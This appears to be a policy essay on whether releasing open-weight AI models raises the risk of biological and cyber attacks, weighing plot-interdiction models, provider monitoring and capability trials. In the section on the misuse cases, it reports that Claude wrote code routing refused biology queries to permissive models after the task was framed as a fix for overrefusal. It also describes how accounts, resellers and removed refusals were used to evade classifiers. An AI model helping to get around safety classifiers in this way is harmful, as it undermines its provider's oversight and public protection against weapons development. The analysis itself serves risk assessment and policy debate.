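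In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) used court records and other public sources to identify 35 jihadist plots to attack Americans between September 2001 and June 2011. Of these, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempted one. Plots rarely have a clear start date, so Kaplan worked out the earliest and latest plausible start dates, which he could do for 30 of the plots. For a plot against the Fort Dix army base, the earliest was the day the men practised shooting together, and the latest was the day one of them scouted the base, seven months later.

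He estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average, with 95 per cent lasting between 33 and 750 days. Multiplying the number of plots begun each year by their average length suggests that about three were under way at any time. The skeptics are right that plotters usually need months. But the 270-day average includes plots that police cut short, so it doesn't measure how long a plot takes to reach an attack. Most of the plots also involved guns or bombs, and a biological weapon would probably take longer.

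### What happens if AI makes plots faster or quieter

A simpler version of the queue leaves out the number of agents. Suppose that police detect a hidden plot at a constant rate *d*, that the plotters complete it at a constant rate *c*, and that police always act in time once they have detected it. At every moment the chances of detection and completion are in the ratio *d* to *c*, so the share of plots that police stop is

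**d / (d + c)**

If police would take an average of 12 months to detect a plot and plotters would take an average of 24 months to complete it, the detection rate *d* is 1/12 a month, the completion rate *c* is 1/24 a month, and police stop two thirds of plots. If AI help halves the completion time, *c* rises to 1/12 and police stop half. If the plotters also need fewer accomplices, and this halves the detection rate, *d* falls to 1/24 and police stop a third. With the same police effort, the share of plots that end in an attack has doubled from one third to two thirds.

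Constant rates simplify the calculation, but they imply that a plot is as likely to be completed on its first day as on any later one. This is inconsistent with Kaplan's 2012 data, which better fit a model with one stage for choosing a target and method and another for carrying out the plan. The table therefore compares the constant-rate results with two alternatives. In the first, completing a plot takes exactly the stated time. In the second, the chance of detection rises and falls with the plotters' activity, so that detection is always twice as likely as completion at the outset.

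| Assumption about the plot | Stopped, constant rates | Stopped, exact completion time | Stopped, detection follows activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection averages 12 months, completion 24 | 67% | 86% | 67% |
| AI halves completion time | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| Fewer accomplices also halve the chance of detection | 33% | 39% | 50% |

If the completion time is exact, the share of plots that get through rises from 14 to 61 per cent. If detection depends on activity, speed makes no difference, because plotters who work twice as fast also expose themselves twice as fast. They benefit only from doing fewer things that police could notice.

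Kaplan (2015) assumes that the chance of detecting a plot rises with the plotters' activity. Attackers become more active as the attack approaches, which gives agents more to notice. In a blog post, Kaplan reports that the American plot data are consistent with this assumption. He estimates that 80 per cent of plots were stopped, so at any moment a hidden plot was about four times as likely to be detected as to be carried out. If a model removed half the signals, the ratio would fall to two to one, and the share of plots getting through would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

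The assumption that fits best depends on how a plot becomes visible. Buying equipment exposes a plotter once, no matter how fast he works, while a smelly workshop exposes him for as long as he uses it. An AI model that diagnosed failures like Aum's could shorten a project and reduce the number of visible acts, but it would do less to hide the purchases that every maker of the weapon has to make.

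Kaplan also asks how many agents a government should employ, given that each extra agent finds fewer plots than the last. He weighs salaries against the usual harm from terrorist attacks and arrives at 2,080 agents for the United States, compared with the 2,398 the FBI had on counterterrorism in 2004. By this reasoning, stopping every attack isn't worth the expense. But the result depends on the typical number of deaths in an attack, and a plot that might kill a million people would justify far more effort. A detection rate that is acceptable for shootings and pipe bombs may be much too low for an engineered virus.

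### Known plots, informants and lone actors

Other counts of American plots give similar shares. The Heritage Foundation's *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11* lists 53 of 60 as thwarted, or 88 per cent. Jenkins (2017), in *The Origins of America's Jihadists*, identifies 86 plots and 22 attacks, which gives 80 per cent if the two groups do not overlap. All these counts include only discovered plots. The public nearly always learns of an attack, but an abandoned plot may leave no record.

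Some of the people police arrested would also have given up or failed. If that was true of half the 28 plots in Kaplan's sample that ended in arrests, police would have prevented 14 attacks while seven went ahead, a success rate of two thirds instead of 80 per cent. The seven include bombs in a shoe, in a passenger's underwear and in a car in Times Square. These plots went undetected, but the bombs killed nobody because making them work was technically difficult.

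The number of plots also depends on how a plot is defined. One earlier study listed 40 jihadist plots, but it added only nine to Kaplan's list after he excluded those without specific plans to attack Americans. According to his slides, a former New York police official helped him remove "campfire plots" and other cases that were mostly talk. Courts may also convict suspects of less than police first suspected, as in a British ricin case of 2003. Police suspected a cell linked to al-Qaeda, but the main suspect's conviction in the case was for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, and none of the others charged was convicted.

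The same records can also understate what policing achieves, because they omit people who never began a plot for fear of arrest. In his slides, Kaplan gives two readings of his estimate that only about three plots were under way at a time. The threat may have been too small to justify the spending, or the spending may have kept it small. If policing also helps explain the long absence of biological attacks, a tool that made plots harder to detect would weaken that protection.

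Informants make the figures even harder to interpret. In the Fort Dix case, an informant travelled with one of the plotters to scout the base. In a plot against synagogues in the Bronx, another informant posed as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist group and became, according to the New York Times, "a critical member of the men's plot". An arrest in such cases may remove a dangerous person, but it doesn't show that he could have carried out an attack without the informant's help.

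One of the main risks for a plotter who needs other people is that any expert, supplier or recruit he approaches may be a police informant. Private advice from an open model therefore threatens police efforts to stop a plot more directly than help that speeds up his work, because it removes a signal police might have seen, while faster work only shortens the time they have to see it.

Police can detect people who act alone. Kaplan writes that individuals or small groups were behind most of the American plots, and police still stopped four out of five. Many people described as lone actors also seek encouragement, weapons or money from others. Sief Allah H. had his wife's help and contacts abroad, and Saiyed had a handler. A model can replace an adviser more easily than it can replace a movement that offers money, guns and a sense of importance.

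Breivik acted without such a movement, and so did Bruce Ivins, if the government was right about him. Police did not learn enough about either man in time. The skeptics' argument therefore applies best to groups and to individuals who need other people, and least to a solitary person who already has the money, the patience and a private place to work. If technical advice is all he still needs from others, an open model would leave police with little more than his purchases to go on. With a closed model, the company running it might also notice his questions.

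## Anthropic's 2026 biological misuse cases and what a provider can see

A company that runs a closed model can notice a user's questions only if it is looking and knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is an unusually detailed account of what one such company found. It deals mostly with hacking, surveillance, fraud and other misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, but its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also help somebody develop a weapon. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

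Anthropic calls these people working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm or were trying to build a weapon. It withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### The five cases

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and long-lasting pain. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the applicants wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and escape immunity. They appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, although the classifier had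 apparently blocked every exchange connected with the request.

The investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service, under which nobody keeps a record of the conversations. But its developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and false accounts outside that service. Anthropic could read this work, in which the developers described academic researchers as customers who were annoyed by Claude's refusals.

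The same month, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution whose staff probably had samples of the virus, but the plan was at a very early stage. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models had given mainly clerical help with data, study design and writing.

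Another suspicious account turned out to be a relay that resold Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. It proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to find out how to weaken a virus.

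The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One built an atlas of venom molecules and software for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and they could not detect what an expert intended to do with a new compound.

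Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. For the two toxin researchers, the formal reason was that they had used Claude from an unsupported region.

Separately, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some were notably dual-use (usable for peaceful or harmful ends), so the total cannot serve as a count of attempts to make weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which goes further than Anthropic did. The company did not identify the projects or say how many were dual-use, as the physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*.

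### Whether the secrecy points to weapons

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former American officials who reviewed the report before its release found it alarming. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Susan Monarez, who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the findings real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to try to build harmful pathogens. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, so Weber was stating as fact something Anthropic had not established.

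Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens Anthropic described are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armed forces, including the US military, also fund research on diseases that endanger their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them and whether there was other evidence of such a programme in their country. He thought it would be a leap to infer a weapons programme from these cases.

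The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone in a blocked country needs a false location to use Claude, including a battery chemist in the same city. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the help that their American and European colleagues already have. The toxin researcher's request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way. It might reflect military secrecy or ordinary confidentiality.

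Anthropic argues that skilled attackers will make their work look innocent, and that some researchers may not know what their work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. In a separate post about safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical programmes. The suspicion therefore has some basis, but if weapons work looks just like medical research, Anthropic cannot tell from the conversations alone which it is seeing.

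Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people read the report. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*. Anthropic concludes from the cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to trusted users, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights. Elsewhere in the report, it accuses Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, and both companies publish open-weight models.

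Some researchers already distrusted Anthropic's motives. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model quietly passed requests to a weaker model if they looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers called this an effort to hamstring open-source research, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

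Several of the report's admissions are awkward for Anthropic, including that its newest Opus model wrote the orthopoxvirus application and that a banned operator came back. These admissions make it less likely that the company invented or greatly exaggerated the cases. But a company can also mislead through its choice of examples, and outsiders cannot check that choice while the names and conversations remain secret. Reviewing a report, as Weber and Monarez did, is a weaker check than auditing the conversations behind it.

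### No lone mass murderer

Skeptics can point out that none of the people in the five cases resembles the disturbed loner in Amodei's essay. All were trained scientists, and several had the support of institutions, state funding or laboratories. Claude saved them time on planning, analysis and paperwork that they could probably have done without it. This fits the view, held by most of the experts Transformer interviewed, that AI would help a skilled virologist more than an untrained person.

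The absence of a loner from the cases is weaker evidence of how many exist. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones, and in biology it chose to report on people who might be hiding their aims. It regards open malice as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. Someone who asked Claude outright how to kill a city's population would probably have been refused and left out of the case studies. The 30-day search also covered only activity linked to state institutions. A count of blocked requests from people who openly wanted mass death, with an estimate of how many were serious, would be much better evidence for either side.

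If the cases support a worry, it is mainly about states, whereas the tail-risk argument against open release is mainly about individuals. Weber wants to deny Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers access to the most capable models, and publishing the weights of such a model would defeat that policy. However, a government can also train its own model, and Anthropic would not see how that model was used. Amodei himself writes that it does not matter whether authoritarian governments' models have open weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one they train in secret and give only to their armed forces and security services.

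### What disappears with a downloaded model

Critics of open release can reply that the public knows about these scientists only because a company could see what they were doing. The police in Cologne and Gujarat had to work from purchases, tips and behaviour, while Anthropic had the conversations, which ran to thousands of messages in the bird flu case, and login records linking accounts. It learned that one toxin researcher had state backing because the researcher told Claude, and it learned of the other's national programme from progress reports that Claude helped write.

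The report's section on conventional weapons has a clearer example of hostile use. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to work out why. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic could follow this one almost as it happened. However, Anthropic's safeguards did not block every request, and the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

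Monitoring also gives a company several ways to respond. Anthropic's safeguards pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models. The company also warned other AI laboratories and governments about the chikungunya platform and used what it learned to improve its filters. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this for a copy run at home. A hosting company that rents out the same model could watch for misuse, but anyone with suitable hardware can avoid that monitoring by running the model themselves.

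Banning an account does not disable a system that already runs without the provider's model. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and program a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on the service's own premises with local AI models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account cut off further design work with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

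### How much a leaky monitor is worth

Skeptics can reasonably answer that Anthropic's monitoring already had many gaps. After the company banned the chikungunya platform's accounts in May, the operator returned within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. The developers also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse was sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

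Anthropic was itself responsible for other gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company did not run its biological classifiers on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access through those platforms. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the five cases but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. He said that no American policy requires companies to have their models evaluated for biological risks that could threaten national security. Keeping weights closed lets a provider monitor how its models are used but doesn't require it to monitor them well.

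Even poor monitoring can catch someone who needs help for a long time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a dangerous project. If the months are independent, its chance of noticing within two years is

**1 − 0.9^24 = 92 per cent**

The provider will miss a user every month if he has found a channel it cannot see, so its chances of noticing him in different months are not independent. If half of all dangerous users find such a channel, the provider notices only 46 per cent of dangerous users instead of 92 per cent. That is still better than with a model that people run privately on their own machines, where the provider notices none of them.

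A provider can also notice a misuser without stopping him. Banning an anonymous account delays its owner by a few days, as it did the chikungunya platform's operator. A ban protects the public only if that delay matters or if the provider gives the authorities enough information to find him, which would raise the detection rate in the interdiction formula. Anthropic shared its findings about the platform with governments, but nobody has said publicly whether any of them acted.

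The use of more permissive models helps the skeptics less than it seems to. The platform's developers kept returning to Claude under false names, which suggests that it offered something the other models lacked, though perhaps only in programming. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model received the refused requests or whether that model answered them. Without that information, we can't tell how much Claude's refusals held the scientists back, or whether a downloadable model would have given them anything new.

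The people who evaded Anthropic's controls most successfully were professional developers with paying customers and a supply of false accounts. A loner of average ability would find this harder and would be more likely to ask his questions from an account traceable to him. Provider monitoring is therefore probably more effective against the kind of attacker Amodei fears than against the scientists in the report. But a provider could not monitor a loner who had the money and skill to run a downloaded model.

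## Llama 2, gpt-oss and Beam as tests of the claim that the help already exists

Nobody can monitor a loner who runs a downloaded model, but skeptics have argued since the first capable open models appeared that this matters little if the model gives him no help he could not already get. In 2023 they said that search engines and libraries already offered the same help. By 2026 developers were saying that other open models did.

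### The Llama 2 exercise

Within two days of Meta's release of Llama 2 in 2023, other people had published an altered version of a smaller Llama 2 model that no longer refused harmful requests. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examines what such alterations would mean once models became more capable. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio had 17 people play would-be bioterrorists and ask two versions of the largest Llama 2 model how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. One version still had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had trained the other to answer everything, and the researchers had then trained it further on virology papers.

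The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had between one and three hours and could search the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply. Gopal and colleagues chose the 1918 virus because it killed tens of millions of people but would probably not spread today, since most people have some immunity from exposure to its modern descendants. They estimated a chance of about 95 per cent that it would not spread.

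Because Llama 2's safeguards were weak and a more innocent request might have got past them, participants had to make their murderous intentions obvious, which no real attacker would do. When requests were openly malicious, the guarded version behaved like a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. The guarded version almost always refused them, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful.

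No participant finished with a complete plan, though one came very close. The altered model invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of participants' time. When participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the model about it themselves and found that it could answer. But unlike a novice, the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were. They estimated that training Llama 2 cost Meta roughly $5 million, while removing its safeguards cost about $200. They proposed that anyone who publishes a model's weights be liable for a catastrophe that follows and be required to insure against it.

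### The missing control group

*Propaganda or Science*, by 1a3orn, points out that the exercise had no participants who used only a search engine, and that the researchers drew up their checklist of the necessary information from published sources. An expert could therefore find all of that information without Llama 2, but the exercise did not show how much of it a non-expert could.

Comparing the guarded model with the altered one shows how much help the refusals withheld, but not how much the model adds to what people can already find on the internet. If a search engine would have helped the participants just as much, removing the refusals did no harm.

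Critics had complained that the team trained a model on public virology papers and then blamed the model for containing that information. The paper's second version said that this training had made no appreciable difference, and 1a3orn also objected that it included no experiment to support the claim. 1a3orn remarked that the claim would be good news if true, because developers could leave virology out of a model's training and release the model without much fear that somebody would add the knowledge back.

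Two of the paper's authors replied online. One agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly helped non-experts. This author said the team had considered including such a group and decided against it. Both said their main concern was future models, which would make fewer mistakes and work more like a cheap expert tutor than a reference book. One challenged skeptics to say whether they would also bet that AI would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

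1a3orn replied that an attacker would get nearly as much from a tutor in ordinary biotechnology as from one willing to discuss weapons. Most useful laboratory questions sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. If that is right, much of the danger comes from capable models in general, and keeping the weights private removes only part of it. The argument is stronger for a single question than for a long project, because a provider that reads thousands of messages can notice their combined purpose.

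Another critic asked why anyone worried about future models would run a small, uncontrolled study of a present one. One author had already explained that a demonstration would make the point clearer to policymakers, so the exercise is better treated as an illustration of the argument than as a test of it. It showed that safeguards on published weights are cheap to remove and that the model answers once they are gone. Evidence on what novices gain from a model beyond what the internet offers came two years later with Active Site's trial, which included the control group this exercise lacked.

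### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of other open models had usually estimated the harm by reporting how often the released version refused dangerous requests. That rate is a poor guide to how the model will behave once somebody has altered it, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing might.

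In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that such an attacker could not raise the model to what it calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat. It also concluded that publishing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

To assess whether the altered gpt-oss reached High capability, OpenAI compared it with its closed model o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below that level. The testers used a version of o3 without refusals. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

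Wallace and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss would advance open models by comparing an altered version with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download. The altered version was generally the strongest of the four. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests and was clearly ahead of all three other models on a new set of troubleshooting questions. But on most of the tests, at least one of the other models came close. OpenAI had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understated how good they could become.

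These results support release because an attacker who already had DeepSeek or Kimi would have gained little by switching to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the same study only for the finding that gpt-oss could add new capabilities. Both readings are accurate. Whether a small increase is acceptable depends on how large the risk already was and how much people benefit from the model, which test scores don't measure.

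The two comparisons also differ in kind. Nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 without its safeguards, so an attacker could not use it as a substitute. It served as a marker for a fixed limit, OpenAI's High level in biology, and that limit was close. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High only a month earlier. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach that level.

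Models with equal scores can also differ in who can use them. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single professional graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one on machines with as little as 16. A model that scores no higher than others can still add to the risk if more people can run it privately. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models might differ in ease of use in ways their tests missed.

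The gpt-oss release also partly tested 1a3orn's idea of leaving virology out of the training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. Removing part of the material evidently had little effect, though removing nearly all of it might have more.

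### Beam and the comparison with Kimi K3

Beam is the first open-weight model from Reflection, an American AI company. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam's biological abilities with those of 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Beam came eighth of the 13 in general molecular biology, tied for third in virology troubleshooting and came eleventh in a practical DNA design task. It came first on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, with 61 per cent, but four other models scored at least 60 per cent.

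Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people, recruited by an outside firm, who had no scientific education and nothing beyond an undergraduate degree. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus as in the Llama 2 exercise. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had, and they could consult nothing else. An expert scored each plan on 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

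| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

One person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection saw slight evidence that Beam was the safer of the two models, but concluded only that neither gives novices material help. It acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, the trial covered a single pathogen, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

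Reflection's conclusion goes beyond what the trial can support, because no group worked without a model. The Llama 2 exercise also lacked such a group, but its researchers drew an alarming conclusion rather than a reassuring one. The low scores are still informative, because a model cannot have raised a person's score by more than the score itself. The 17 people who scored zero therefore got no help that this scoring could detect. The person who scored 56 may have owed nearly all of that score to Kimi K3, or very little of it.

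The one high scorer matters more to the tail-risk argument than the other 19 participants, because a median of zero reveals as little about rare capable novices as it does about rare deadly attacks. Reflection is right that a single high score makes the averages unreliable. But that score is also the result most worth following up, to find out whether the participant had unusual ability and whether a larger group would include others like him.

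None of the ten people who used Beam did comparably well, but ten is too few to show that novices who can do so are rare. The calculation applied earlier to 50 years without an attack gives an upper bound of about 26 per cent here, so as many as a quarter of similar novices could do well with Beam, although the true share may be close to zero.

Refusals could explain some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 per cent. In its account of the trial, Reflection doesn't distinguish refusals from bad advice or mention removing the refusals first, as OpenAI had done. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said her team had found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open models. If refusals held the Beam group back, an attacker who removed them could get more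 out of the model than the participants did. But Guerra also regards getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack, which supports the skeptics.

### How the baseline moved

When 1a3orn set out the substitution principle in 2023, the alternatives were the internet, textbooks and videos. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a fixed limit and with other AI models, both open and closed, and defended its release partly by pointing to DeepSeek and Kimi. In 2026 Reflection compared Beam with other open models, including gpt-oss, and Beam looked ordinary beside them.

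The claim that "the help already exists" therefore changed meaning. In 1a3orn's version, open models as a class add little to what people could do without AI, and if so, a developer could publish any of them without much concern. In Reflection's version, Beam adds little to the open models that people already have. This could be true even if those models together had made an attack much easier. The trial assumes that Kimi K3 is already available, so it cannot show whether publishing Kimi K3 was safe.

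Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as Limited, meaning it causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open models. Under this definition, an extremely dangerous model could still count as Limited if every comparable model were just as dangerous. Reflection also mentions practical barriers to an attack, which are relevant regardless of how Beam compares with other models, but its trial did not test them.

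How significant Beam's score on the pathogen test seems depends on the baseline. Its 61 per cent is almost double SecureBio's 31 per cent reference score for human experts, but less than half a point above the score of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Someone who could compare Beam only with experts and textbooks would probably want to investigate further, while someone who compared it with GLM-5.2 would see nothing new, though neither comparison measures the chance of an attack.

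*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses comparing a release with existing alternatives, but says that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It adds that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm will follow. People can keep training a published model, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards fail. A model that is no more dangerous than its rivals at release may therefore become more dangerous than them later.

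### Ten small increases

A series of minor increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the risk of a mass-casualty attack by 10 per cent above its level just before that release. After the tenth, the risk has grown by a factor of

**1.1^10 ≈ 2.6**

The table shows the same series with the risk before the first release set at 100. The figures are invented.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Risk afterwards | Increase since the start |
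|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 5th | 10% | 161 | 61% |
| 8th | 10% | 214 | 114% |
| 10th | 10% | 259 | 159% |

Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10 per cent, but the percentage applies to a growing total, so the tenth release adds about 24 points, compared with 10 for the first. A regulator that wanted to stop the risk from doubling would approve all ten releases if it compared each with the one before, but would stop the eighth if it compared each with the starting level. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any obvious jump.

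Increases of this size would also be hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several percentage points wide. A trial with 20 people has almost no chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise, since even Active Site's much larger trial would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. Ten developers in a row could each honestly report no significant difference while the total more than doubled.

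Skeptics can reply that the calculation assumes every release adds risk, which is what it needs to prove. If the first release raised the risk by 10 per cent and the next nine were no more capable, the risk would stay about 10 per cent above its original level. Better defences, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, could also lower it. Beam ranked in the middle or lower on most of Reflection's tests, so it looks more like a match for existing models than an advance on them.

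Even so, some releases must have made open models noticeably more capable. In 2023 the best open model invented references and misled its users. Three years later, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test. Downloadable models can now do much more, though nobody has measured how much this changed the risk of an attack. A developer that compares its model only with the newest rival will not notice the change.

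### Whether one developer's restraint matters

If Reflection had kept Beam to itself, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead. Eight of the 12 models in Reflection's comparison came from Chinese companies, so even a rule that bound every American developer would have left most of them available. Withholding Beam would have denied it to researchers and businesses while making the public almost no safer. The skeptics are right that a single developer changes little by withholding a model that is no more useful to attackers than those already available.

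The first developer to publish at a new level of capability can't use this reasoning, because no equivalent model exists yet. Its decision sets the baseline for later developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, where the argument from substitutes is weakest. But publishing a model that is behind the best closed models would also give attackers something new if it is well ahead of other open models and the closed models' safeguards work reasonably well.

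A leading developer may answer that a rival will soon publish something similar. If the rival is six months behind, waiting avoids only six months of added risk. Whether this is worth the lost benefits depends on the size of the risk and on what defenders do with the time. The developer may also be wrong about the rival, or may help make its prediction come true, since publishing a model makes it easier for others to catch up.

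The skeptics' answer also requires an existing model that is equivalent in practice, and similar test scores don't establish that. Reflection advertises that Beam answers requests with a third to a quarter of the computing that many models of its class use. Cheaper answers benefit ordinary users, but they also let more people use the same level of help. With 501 billion parameters, Beam is far too large for an ordinary home computer, so the savings probably matter more for groups with some money than for a person acting alone.

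When all ten developers in the example reason this way, each can be right that its own restraint would have achieved little, but together they raised the risk by a factor of 2.6. The argument from substitutes is therefore good advice for a single developer that cannot influence the rest, but much weaker for a government or industry body that could influence several of them. How many it could influence is a political question, and it may be too few because so many of the strongest open models come from China.

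A better trial could inform both decisions. One group of novices would use only the internet, a second would also have the best open model already available, and a third would have the internet and the new model. With refusals removed from both models and far more than 20 participants, the difference between the second and third groups would estimate what the new release adds to existing open models. The difference between the first and third would estimate the total gain from open models over the internet alone. If the new release added little but the total gain was large, withholding it would achieve little, and protection would have to come from joint limits on later releases or from defences that work whatever model an attacker has.

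## Cyberattacks on infrastructure, where no laboratory is needed

Most of the evidence so far concerns biology, where an attacker has to keep microbes alive and may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment worked. An attack on a power grid or a hospital's computers has neither obstacle. A hacker can practise at home, find out within seconds whether a program runs, and copy a working one for free. If laboratory skill is the main protection against amateur bioterrorists, open models should be more dangerous in the hands of hackers, unless the skeptics' other objections hold.

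### Attacks on power grids and a chemical plant

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 230,000 customers for one to six hours. It was the first publicly acknowledged successful cyberattack on a power grid. On 17 December 2016, a second attack hit a substation outside Kyiv, and the capital lost a fifth of its power for just over an hour. Investigators attribute both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

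The 2015 intruders had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. For the 2016 attack, they used software written specifically for electrical grids. Analysts later concluded that the intruders had also hoped to damage equipment when engineers restored the power, which could have prolonged the blackout for weeks or months, but this part of the attack failed.

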